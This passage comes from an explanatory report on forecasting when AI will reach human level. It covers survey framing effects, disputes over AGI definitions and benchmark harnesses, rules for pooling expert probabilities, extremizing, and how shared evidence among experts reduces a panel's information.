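Grace and colleagues find the gap surprising and say that they don't know what accounts for it. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that a change of wording has changed the answer. They also suggest that respondents may not think of tasks and occupations as so closely connected. And they note two differences in how they asked:

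- Only the HLMI questions came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption.
- Before the question on full automation, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go, and forecast that as well.

The instruction about disruption probably explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose respondents saw a 20% chance of a disaster that ended AI research for good. Their overall probability would reach 50% when their forecast assuming no disruption reached 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That would delay the 50% date, but probably not by 69 years.

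The sequence of occupations is a more promising explanation. Someone who has just thought of the job they consider hardest to automate has a specific reason to give a late date, whereas "every task" is abstract and brings no particular obstacle to mind. But the 2023 data can't confirm this, because everyone who answered the question on full automation had gone through the same sequence.

The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the round published in September 2026, it was 56 years, with 50% dates of 2042 and 2098, and according to Portfolio the organisers still couldn't fully explain it. Averaging the two dates from 2023 gives a year around 2081, which is no more meaningful than the 50% in the example above.

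The choice of milestone also affects forecasts about methods. Researchers have a couple of decades to find new ideas if human-level AI arrives in 2047, but most of a century if it arrives in 2116, so the first system to qualify is much more likely to use a method that doesn't exist today if the later date is right.

Even the same abbreviation can mean different things. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is much less demanding than the AI Impacts definition, so plotting both surveys' HLMI dates on one line would be misleading.

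### One model, two scores

Disagreement about "human-level" became harder to ignore in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition, and said that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in a definition he shared, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

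Much of the argument was about a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. It puts an AI system in unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal and plan. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the benchmark, gives two results for the same model:

- Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, and this one lets any company's model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write.
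- Astra scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations so that it can go on using earlier work.

ARC Prize argues that the score from the standard harness should count because it gives a fair comparison between companies and because a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI had already argued for the other set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It showed that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. A person playing these games remembers their own reasoning, so a test that discards a model's reasoning arguably handicaps it.

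Both arguments are reasonable because one is about a model and the other is about a system. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. A forecaster thinking of the model could say that AI is still well short of human level on this test, while one thinking of the system could say that it has caught up, since Astra with the adapter also used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

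A perfect score still wouldn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says it isn't claiming Astra meets that standard. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Puzzle games are poor evidence about that, and Astra's 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step office workflows is more relevant. So is its fall in the rankings on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports.

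Astra also shows how hard it would be to say which methods had produced AGI. While playing, it wrote compact notes on objects, rules and plans in an invented algebraic shorthand. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum user, gleem, quotes Marcus as saying it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product use symbolic models of the world, which he has promoted for years. But a neural network wrote the symbols, and no programmer supplied the rules. If everyone agreed that Astra was AGI, supporters of deep learning and of symbolic AI could both say they had been right.

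### Fixing the definition

One remedy is to give every respondent the same definition. The October 2026 poll of 103 researchers did this for AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech, 22.3% of the researchers said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it was impossible.

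These people had access to the same AI systems, so their dispute over whether AGI exists today is probably at least partly about what counts as a wide range of tasks or a well-trained human, though a shared definition wouldn't remove disagreement about the facts. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, describes a similar split on a panel she sat on, where one person said AGI might never happen and another said it already had. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that some people define AGI by benchmark results, and others by a system's internal workings or its economic impact.

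The poll's question on methods also seems to have been unclear. About 23 people said that AGI already exists, but only about 20 said that current methods are sufficient for it. So at least three people seem to think AGI exists but did not say that current methods are enough to build it. Perhaps they had a more impressive AGI in mind, or took "current methods" to exclude the newest systems. Another 26.2% said current methods might be sufficient, which could mean almost any probability.

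Organisers can write longer definitions, but these create other problems. In the market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer, a hybrid design counts only if attention does more than half of the mixing of information between parts of the input, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. If that is unclear, the answer depends on how the developer markets the product. This rule could settle the bet, but few people who care about the future of AI want a forecast of how a product will be marketed.

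The market on robotic AGI has an even longer definition, which allows added memory, recurrent connections and several other kinds of layer. A trader still asked what it means for a system to have a transformer "at its core", since a large system made of many parts may not have a core.

A strict definition of human-level AI can also exclude the thing people want to forecast. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive abilities, each weighted 10%, which makes it clear where a system falls short. The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* objects that obvious AGIs might exist for a hundred years without meeting this definition. An AI that did nearly every job but had an unusual kind of memory might be an example.

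People also don't always absorb a definition they are given. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although respondents to the survey they are summarising were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. If professional reviewers can misread the definition, some respondents probably did too.

### Asking about each reading separately

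Organisers could instead ask for a probability under each of the four readings. In the example of the divided panel, this would show that everyone agrees. It would also help organisers catch errors, since anyone who gives scaling alone a higher probability than deep learning has made a mistake.

Asking several versions of a question requires either a longer survey or fewer answers to each version. If AI Impacts split 1,580 people equally between four versions, each would get 395 answers, and the margin of error would double. A wider margin around the answer to a clear question is still better than a narrow margin around the 50% in the example above.

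If everyone answers all four versions, the margin stays small, but the questions may influence one another. Someone who has just given 10% to scaling alone may feel that the next answer should be noticeably higher. The gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour is a reason to take such effects seriously. Organisers could vary the order of the questions between respondents and check whether the answers change.

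Asking separate questions also requires drawing boundaries between the readings, and people disagree about where those boundaries lie. The November 2020 forum poll had this problem with its "insights" on the level of deep learning. Concrete examples would help. Survey designers could specify whether continual learning, a new training procedure or a memory that changes the model's parameters would count as a new idea. The examples would need regular updates, which would make it harder to compare results from different years.

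### Asking respondents what they meant

The easiest remedy is to ask a follow-up question, "Which of these did you have in mind?" This adds a few seconds and lets organisers report a pooled forecast for each reading. The divided panel's meaningless 50% would become 10% among respondents who had scaling alone in mind and 90% among those who had any deep learning in mind.

However, the two groups would have chosen their own readings, and the choice may be related to their opinions. A researcher who is sceptical of AI companies might take "current methods" to mean bigger chatbots, while an enthusiast might take it to mean everything that neural networks could become. The 10% would then come mostly from sceptics and the 90% mostly from enthusiasts, and nobody would know how either group would answer the other group's question. Some people may also have had no definite reading in mind when they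 answered, and would later pick whichever one made their answer look sensible.

A follow-up question still helps a lot when a survey has room for only one main question. It would have been especially useful in the AAAI survey, where it could have shown how many of the 76% rejected only bigger models and how many rejected the whole approach.

None of these remedies would make experts agree. Sarma et al. find that unclear definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, and that colleagues with the same background and data still reach very different conclusions.

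## How are many probabilities turned into one?

The forecasts on Barnett's Metaculus question about deep learning had a median of 95% and a mean of 84.8%. Both numbers summarise the same forecasts, so the ten-point gap comes entirely from the rule for combining them. Whoever pools the forecasts has to choose a rule even when everyone on the panel reads the question the same way.

No method of pooling is the obvious choice. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the choice depends on what the pool is for. A committee that wants a fair compromise may care most about giving every member an equal say. A funder who wants the most accurate number should consider what evidence the experts have and whether they all have the same evidence.

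### Four pooling rules

Suppose five researchers give current methods a 2%, 60%, 90%, 95% and 99% chance of being enough. There are four common ways to combine their answers:

- The linear pool adds up the n probabilities and divides by n: (p1 + p2 + … + pn) / n. Here it gives 69%. A weighted version counts some people more than others, for example because of their past accuracy.
- The median is the middle answer once they are in order, which is 90%.
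- The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the rest. With k = 1, the average of 60%, 90% and 95% is 82%.
- The geometric mean of odds turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root: (o1 × o2 × … × on)^(1/n). The five odds are about 0.02, 1.5, 9, 19 and 99. Their geometric mean is 3.49, and 3.49 / (1 + 3.49) is a probability of 78%.

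The last rule amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, so statisticians also call it the logarithmic pool. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above that and negative below.

The rules can therefore differ by 21 points on the same five answers. They differ much less when no forecast is close to 0% or 100%. For forecasts of 20%, 60% and 80%, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give 53%.

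### Which forecaster moves the result

The table shows what happens if one of the five researchers changes their answer and the others don't.

| Pool | Original answers | 99% becomes 99.9% | 90% becomes 70% | 2% becomes 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 69% | 69% | 65% | 69% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 82% | 82% | 75% | 82% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 78% | 85% | 73% | 0% |

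In the linear pool, if any forecaster changes their probability by 10 points, the result moves by 2 points. The researcher at 2% still affects the result most, because their forecast is so far from the others. Without it, the linear pool would be 86%.

The median depends on the middle forecast. If the researcher at 2% switched to 89%, the median would still be 90%, but if the one at 90% dropped to 70%, the median would fall to 70% too. The trimmed mean leaves out the forecasts at both ends, so the person at 60% has the most effect on it.

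The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to the most confident forecasts. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about ten, which counts for as much as going from 50% to 91%. This makes sense if the researcher has found evidence that is ten times as strong, but much less sense if they just typed another nine, and people filling in a survey often don't think hard about the difference between 99% and 99.9%.

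A forecast of 0% hardly affects the linear pool, but its odds are zero, so it forces the geometric mean to zero whatever the other four people think. If someone else answers 100%, the geometric mean doesn't exist. Dietrich and List avoid the problem by allowing only forecasts above zero for every possibility. A survey organiser can't do that after the answers have come in, and would have to replace the 0% with some small number. The result depends heavily on which number they choose. The geometric mean gives a pool of 75% if the 0% becomes 1%, 66% if it becomes 0.1%, and 55% if it becomes 0.01%.

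### Adding evidence before or after pooling

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds have a theoretical argument for accepting this drawback. Suppose the five researchers see a new experimental result, and all agree that it would be three times as likely if current methods were enough as it would be if they weren't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, each should multiply their odds by 3. An organiser could pool the updated forecasts, or pool the old ones and then multiply the pooled odds by 3.

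With the geometric mean of odds, the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter, and the answer is 91% either way. With the linear pool, pooling first gives 87% and updating first gives 76%.

Statisticians call a pool that passes this test externally Bayesian. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool passes, with equal or unequal weights. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed the wider theory of combining opinions, and *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) identified all the pools that pass. Dietrich and List explain that these include geometric pools whose weights depend on the forecasts themselves. The median is an example when an odd number of people answer a yes-or-no question. It puts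 all the weight on the middle forecast, and multiplying everyone's odds by 3 doesn't change whose forecast is in the middle.

Dietrich and List worry that without this property someone could manipulate the pooled forecast by choosing when to release evidence. That is a drawback, but the linear pool's 11-point gap is less arbitrary than it looks. The researcher at 2% thought the new result was much less likely than the others did. Averaging first and updating afterwards has the same effect as giving that researcher less weight for predicting the result badly, which seems reasonable.

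### The case for the plain average

Whether the geometric mean of odds is reasonable depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If exactly one expert has the right picture, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability is 5.5%, the plain average. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which is too low here. That method is more suitable when both experts have part of the truth.

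The dispute over whether language models' weaknesses are separate problems or symptoms of one problem is somewhat like this, since the two sides can't both be right.

The plain average also gives the same result however an organiser divides up the alternatives. Suppose two people answer the November 2020 forum poll, on whether deep learning needs further insights to reach AGI, as follows:

| | Small variations | One to three insights | More than three |
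|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Skeptic | 20% | 2% | 78% |

If the poll had asked only whether small variations would be enough, the answers would have been 80% and 20%, and both the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds would be 50%. With three possibilities, the linear pool for small variations is still 50%. A geometric pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each possibility and then scales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 68% for small variations.

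The probability for small variations went up even though nobody changed their mind about it. This happened because the two people disagree about what would be needed otherwise, and a geometric pool lowers the probability of any possibility that one of them considers very unlikely. Dietrich and List note that when there are more than two possibilities, only linear pools both keep a unanimous opinion unchanged and make the pooled probability of each event depend only on people's probabilities for that event. This is a strong argument for using the linear pool in surveys about the route to AGI, where the list of alternatives is always somewhat arbitrary.

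### Why averages are too cautious

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as they predict, so that, for example, 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two different forecasts get positive weight. The average is generally underconfident, meaning its probabilities are too close to the middle.

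The average of perfectly calibrated forecasts can be miscalibrated. For example, someone tosses two fair coins, and you win if both land heads. Ann sees only the first coin. She puts your chance of winning at 50% if it lands heads and 0% if it lands tails, and she is perfectly calibrated. Bob does the same with the second coin. When both say 50%, the average is 50%, but you are certain to win because both coins have landed heads. When one says 50% and the other 0%, the average is 25%, but you are certain to lose.

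Ann and Bob together know everything, but each gives a cautious forecast because there is a coin they can't see. The average of their forecasts is also cautious, so it doesn't reflect what they know together. Other averages have the same problem. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization*, credit Satopää with extending the result to every pool that stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast.

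These theorems assume that the individual forecasters are calibrated, and people often aren't. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, a linear pool tends to become underconfident as the forecasters differ more from one another, but it can stay overconfident if they are all overconfident in similar ways. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* recommends correcting underconfidence by trimming the outlying forecasts, which reduces the spread, but doing this to an overconfident pool would make it more overconfident.

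### Extremizing

A more direct remedy is extremizing, which means pushing the pooled probability further from 50%. The usual method is to multiply the pooled log-odds by a factor a greater than 1, or equivalently to raise the pooled odds to the power a:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

In the example of the five researchers, the pooled odds were 3.49. With a factor of 1.5, they become 3.49^1.5 = 6.5, which raises the pooled probability from 78% to 87%. A factor of 2.5 would raise it to 96%.

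*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving a pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100% might help. One reason applies only to the linear pool. If the right probability is 99%, a forecaster's random error can raise their answer by at most 1 percentage point but can lower it by up to 99, so errors pull the average towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem, and averaging log-odds mostly avoids it.

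Their other reason applies to every pool. A forecaster who knows they have seen only some of the evidence rightly gives an answer closer to 50%, but the average of such answers is too close to 50%, because the group as a whole has seen more evidence than any one member. Suppose five forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. They all answer 60%, so any average of their answers is also 60%. Someone who had all five pieces would have odds of about 7.6 to 1 (1.5 to the fifth power), which is a probability of 88%.

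This only works if the forecasters have different evidence. If all five had read the same paper, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and the right answer would still be 60%. The correct factor in this example is 5 when the evidence is completely separate and 1 when it is completely shared. When the evidence is fully private, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying instead of averaging. For the five researchers at 2%, 60%, 90%, 95% and 99%, starting from even odds, multiplying gives a pooled probability of 99.8%. Choosing between 78% and 99.8% therefore requires estimating how much their evidence overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) criticise the standard practice of averaging and then extremizing as ad hoc, because the two steps assume different explanations of why people disagree.

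### The starting point

Extremizing also depends on the forecasters having started at 50%. In the coin game, a player who has seen neither coin has only a 25% chance of winning. When Ann and Bob both say 50%, both forecasts are higher than that starting point, so the pooled forecast should be above 50%. But extremizing leaves it at 50%, because the log-odds are zero and multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

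The starting probability can change the result a lot. If the five forecasters who all answer 60% on the basis of different evidence had started at 80%, each would have found evidence that lowered their odds from 4:1 to 1.5:1. Someone with all five pieces of evidence would then be at 3%, rather than the 88% that follows from a start of 50%.

For many questions, forecasters can start from past frequencies. Governments survive most votes of confidence, and most borders don't move in a given year. No such record exists for whether a dominant set of AI methods will reach human-level capability. A person might start at 50% out of ignorance, below it because earlier methods fell short, or above it because deep learning has overcome so many supposed limits. An organiser who extremizes a pooled sufficiency forecast away from 50% is assuming, without saying so, that 50% is the right starting point.

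### Tests on geopolitical questions

The best-known evidence for extremizing comes from a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Baron and colleagues used first-year data from the team that eventually won. Its 1,973 forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before January 2012. Questions were open for 56 days on average, and each forecaster attempted about 47.

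Forecasters rated their own expertise on every question. Baron and colleagues split them into a more expert half and a less expert half, then looked for the factor that gave the best Brier score over 80 yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened (1 for yes and 0 for no), so lower is better.

| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Score before extremizing | Score after |
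|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits the theory well. The mean needed more extremizing than the median, and people who rated themselves less expert needed more than those who rated themselves more expert, presumably because they made more cautious forecasts. The half who rated themselves less expert ended up with better scores.

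The size of the improvement is less reliable than the pattern. Baron and colleagues chose each factor to suit the same questions they then used to score it, which makes the improvement look larger than it would on new questions. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most damage on questions of that kind. They present the numbers as an illustration and report that in later research the best factor was sometimes below 1, probably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

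In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula that averages log-odds and then extremizes the result. It beat several widely used pooling methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 forecasters. Even without extremizing, the geometric mean of odds did better than the mean and the median on these data. The best extremizing factor was between about 1.2 and 3.9. Applied to the five researchers' 78%, factors in that range give results from 81% to over 99%.

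Correcting each person's forecasts before pooling them can also work. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) recalibrated the individual forecasts and then averaged their log-odds. This method's Brier score was 26.7% better than the simple average's, and it did better on 86% of the individual problems.

### Tests on Metaculus questions

A forum user compared several pooling methods on a different crowd, using 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, typically with about 80 forecasters each. The results below weight every forecaster equally. The log score is another measure where lower is better, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

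| Pool | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

The geometric mean of odds again beat the mean and the median, but extremizing didn't help this time. It left the Brier score about the same and made the log score clearly worse, which suggests that a few confident misses cancelled out the gains elsewhere. The user's explanation was that Metaculus forecasters were underconfident until around 2020. An extremizing factor that works for a crowd in one year can be wrong for the same crowd a few years later.

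The choice of pooling method also mattered less than having recent forecasts. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.130 to 0.116, a bigger gain than switching from the mean to the geometric mean of odds. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher who also examined the Metaculus evidence, first doubted extremizing but tentatively recommended it after theoretical work gave him a way to choose the extremizing factor without fitting it to past questions.

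### From tournaments to a question about AI

None of these tests used a question much like whether current methods will reach human-level capability. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the tournament questions mostly concerned events more than a month but less than a year ahead, and were chosen so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Tests over longer periods are rare because researchers have to wait for the outcomes. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts on questions about national borders and nuclear powers that Philip Tetlock's research project posed in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be fully settled until 2022.

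A bigger problem than the length of the wait is that there is only one question about whether today's AI methods will be enough. A tournament organiser can estimate the right factor from dozens of resolved questions, and a factor that makes the forecast worse on one question may still improve forecasts on the rest. Here there are no resolved questions to fit the factor to, and no others to make up for a mistake.

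The case for extremizing may also be weaker for questions about AI methods. Baron and colleagues distinguish between evidence that a forecaster lacks but someone else has, and uncertainty that nobody can currently reduce. Only the first justifies extremizing. On a question about an Italian prime minister, one forecaster may follow parliament closely while another reads the business press. But a researcher who gives a 60% forecast about AI methods may know as much as anyone, and be unsure because the decisive experiments haven't happened. AI researchers also tend to read the same papers and use the same models, so they already share much of their evidence.

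Organisers could get some information on how much to extremize by asking forecasters. Baron and colleagues suggest that, after giving a probability, forecasters should also say how likely they think they would be to be right if they had all the available information. A researcher who says 60% to both questions hasn't moved their forecast toward 50% to allow for missing information, so there is no reason to extremize it. The replies would be noisy, since it is hard to judge what other people know, but no AI survey could instead estimate an extremizing factor from its own resolved questions.

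Without that information, the most defensible choice is to report the unextremized pools side by side, preferably with the individual forecasts. Readers who see a mean of 69% and a median of 90% can tell that a minority strongly disagrees with the rest, which they could not tell from either number alone.

### How little a vote share reveals

All these rules combine probabilities, but the AAAI survey reports only that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. That share limits what the average probability could have been, but only very loosely.

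Suppose that everyone who chose one of the "unlikely" answers had a probability between 0% and 40% in mind, and everyone else had one between 40% and 100%. The mean is lowest if everyone is at the bottom of their range:

0.76 × 0% + 0.24 × 40% = 9.6%

It is highest if everyone is at the top:

0.76 × 40% + 0.24 × 100% = 54.4%

The 76/24 split is compatible with any mean from about 10%, which would almost rule out scaling, to about 54%, which would make it slightly more likely than not to work. Both extremes are implausible because they would require everyone on each side to give the same answer. If the answers were spread evenly within each range, the mean would be 32%, but the survey doesn't show that they were.

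The limits also depend on what "unlikely" means. If it covers everything up to 50%, the mean could be anywhere from 12% to 62%. The median must be in the lower range because more than half of the respondents are, so on the original assumption it could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The geometric mean of odds has no limits, since the 24% could include people so close to 100% that they outweigh everyone else, and the 76% could include people just as close to 0%.

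Even a more lopsided vote doesn't show whether the average probability is above or below 50%. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 83% rejected the statement about scaling. If everyone who rejected it gave it a probability below 50%, the mean could still have been as high as 58%.

A survey can narrow the range of possible means without asking for exact numbers. Suppose an organiser offered five bands of 20 points each, from 0–20% to 80–100%. Moving everyone from the bottom of their band to the top would raise the mean by exactly 20 points, however they had answered, compared with almost 45 for the two-way split. Choosing a band would take respondents no longer than choosing between "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

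## What happens when experts share evidence and models?

Overlapping evidence matters for plain averages as well as extremized ones. A survey of 475 AI researchers who have all read the same papers may contain much less information than 475 independent forecasts would.

### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

A simple model shows how much less pooling helps when experts share evidence and models. An expert's error is the gap between their forecast and the forecast that a perfect reading of all the evidence would support. Suppose that n experts are equally accurate, so every error has the same variance, σ², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0, knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error.

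The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

With m independent experts, the variance would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts, which is how many independent experts would be as informative as the correlated group:

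m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, m gets closer to 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If the correlation is 0.1, even a million experts provide no more information than ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low".

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 160 experts | 475 experts |
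|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 160 | 475 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 62 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

These correlations are only illustrations. Measuring the real one would require a long list of settled questions about whether AI methods were sufficient, and no such list exists. This is a serious gap, because raising the correlation from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the value of the largest panel from that of 83 independent experts to that of fewer than ten. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* similarly reports that a combined forecast is quite sensitive to how dependent its sources are.

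As noted earlier, perhaps only 160 of the AAAI survey's 475 respondents answered the questions about AGI. The table shows that if respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.1 or more, answers from the other 315 would have added almost nothing, unless those people differed systematically from the ones who answered.

The spread of experts' answers doesn't show how much error they share, because shared error moves all the answers in the same direction. Suppose that each expert's forecast is typically off by about 20 percentage points and the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3. The average of 475 forecasts will then typically be off by 11 points. A 95% margin of error calculated from the spread of the answers would be about 1.5 points, but the real margin is about 22.

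One expert who thinks differently can therefore improve the pooled forecast a lot. Suppose an organiser finds a 476th expert who is as accurate as the others but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. A plain average would give this person 0.2% of the weight, but the most accurate weighted average would give them 23%, because the other 475 together provide only as much information as 3.3 independent experts.

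### Five experts at 75%

Overlapping evidence causes a different problem when we combine what the experts know. Suppose five experts start from even odds, and each now reports a 75% chance that current methods will be enough. That is odds of 3 to 1, so each has seen evidence that multiplies the odds by 3.

If all five experts have read the same paper, the pooled probability should be 75%. If each has separate evidence of that strength, the pooled odds should be 3^5 = 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Treating one paper as five separate pieces of evidence is double counting. If the evidence partly overlaps, the pooled probability should be between these two figures, such as 90% if the group has two separate pieces of evidence that strong.

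The right answer can also be far below what anyone said. Suppose that all five have followed the same run of impressive AI results, which multiplies the odds by 6. Each has also seen a different discouraging result in their own laboratory, which halves the odds. They all report odds of 3, or 75%, as before. But someone with all the evidence would count the impressive results once and the setbacks five times:

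6 × (1/2)^5 = 0.19

That is a probability of 16%. The situation is plausible in AI research, where everyone sees the same product launches, but one researcher also knows how often a robot drops things and another knows which proofs a model gets wrong.

The correct pooled forecast from five identical reports can therefore be 16%, 75% or 99.6%, and no formula that uses only the reports can determine which. Extremizing by a factor of 2 gives 90% in all three cases, which is an improvement if the evidence was separate but overconfident if it was the same. With the private setbacks, it moves the pooled forecast further from the right answer. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, also found that shared information can affect a combined forecast in surprising ways.

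### What AI forecasters have in common

AI forecasters have many sources in common. Most know the scaling laws, formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how much a model's errors will shrink as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Many know Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which estimates, partly by comparison with the human brain, how much computing power it would take to train human-level AI and when someone could afford it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model uses similar inputs to estimate how fast AI would then improve. According to Sarma and colleagues, these two models are shaping expectations across research, industry and government.

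A newer shared source is METR's series of measurements of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could complete tasks of nearly five hours about half the time. Forecasters who extend this trend share any mistakes in it. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so everyone who had relied on the old numbers had been wrong in the same direction.

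Benchmarks have the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI tests often become too easy within two years, and that some test questions have leaked into training data. Leaked questions inflate models' scores, so forecasters who trust those scores will all be too optimistic.

Forecasters also read one another's work. Much of the writing on AI forecasting appears on blogs and forums, and both Metaculus and the November 2020 forum poll let participants see others' forecasts.

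Experiments suggest that seeing other people's forecasts can make a crowd less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) studied Estimize, a website where users predict companies' earnings. Users who viewed more public information before making a forecast put less weight on their own private information. Because people who were better informed to begin with might also have behaved differently, the researchers ran experiments with the site in which they restricted what randomly selected users could see. They found that independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus. The results convinced Estimize to begin hiding other people's forecasts in November 2015.

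Someone who knows little about AI will probably do better by copying the Metaculus median than by guessing. But their forecast then adds no new information to the crowd forecast, even though it increases the number of forecasters shown on the page.

### What LEAP's panelists wrote

The explanations LEAP collects are some of the best available evidence of how much AI forecasters' reasoning overlaps. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In one question, respondents estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics.

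Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited the same evidence, such as Demis Hassabis's statement in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems. Many also pointed to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to progress on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions for AI. On a question about electricity use, many forecasters started from published projections, such as the Boston Consulting Group's estimate for data centers in 2030.

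Organisers can also introduce a shared error. Before panelists forecast what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, LEAP told them that the current share was 2%. A later version of the same research put the current share between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert predicted 18% for 2030. Some panelists might have predicted more if they had seen the newer figure. Asking more people wouldn't have fixed this, since they would all have seen the same 2%.

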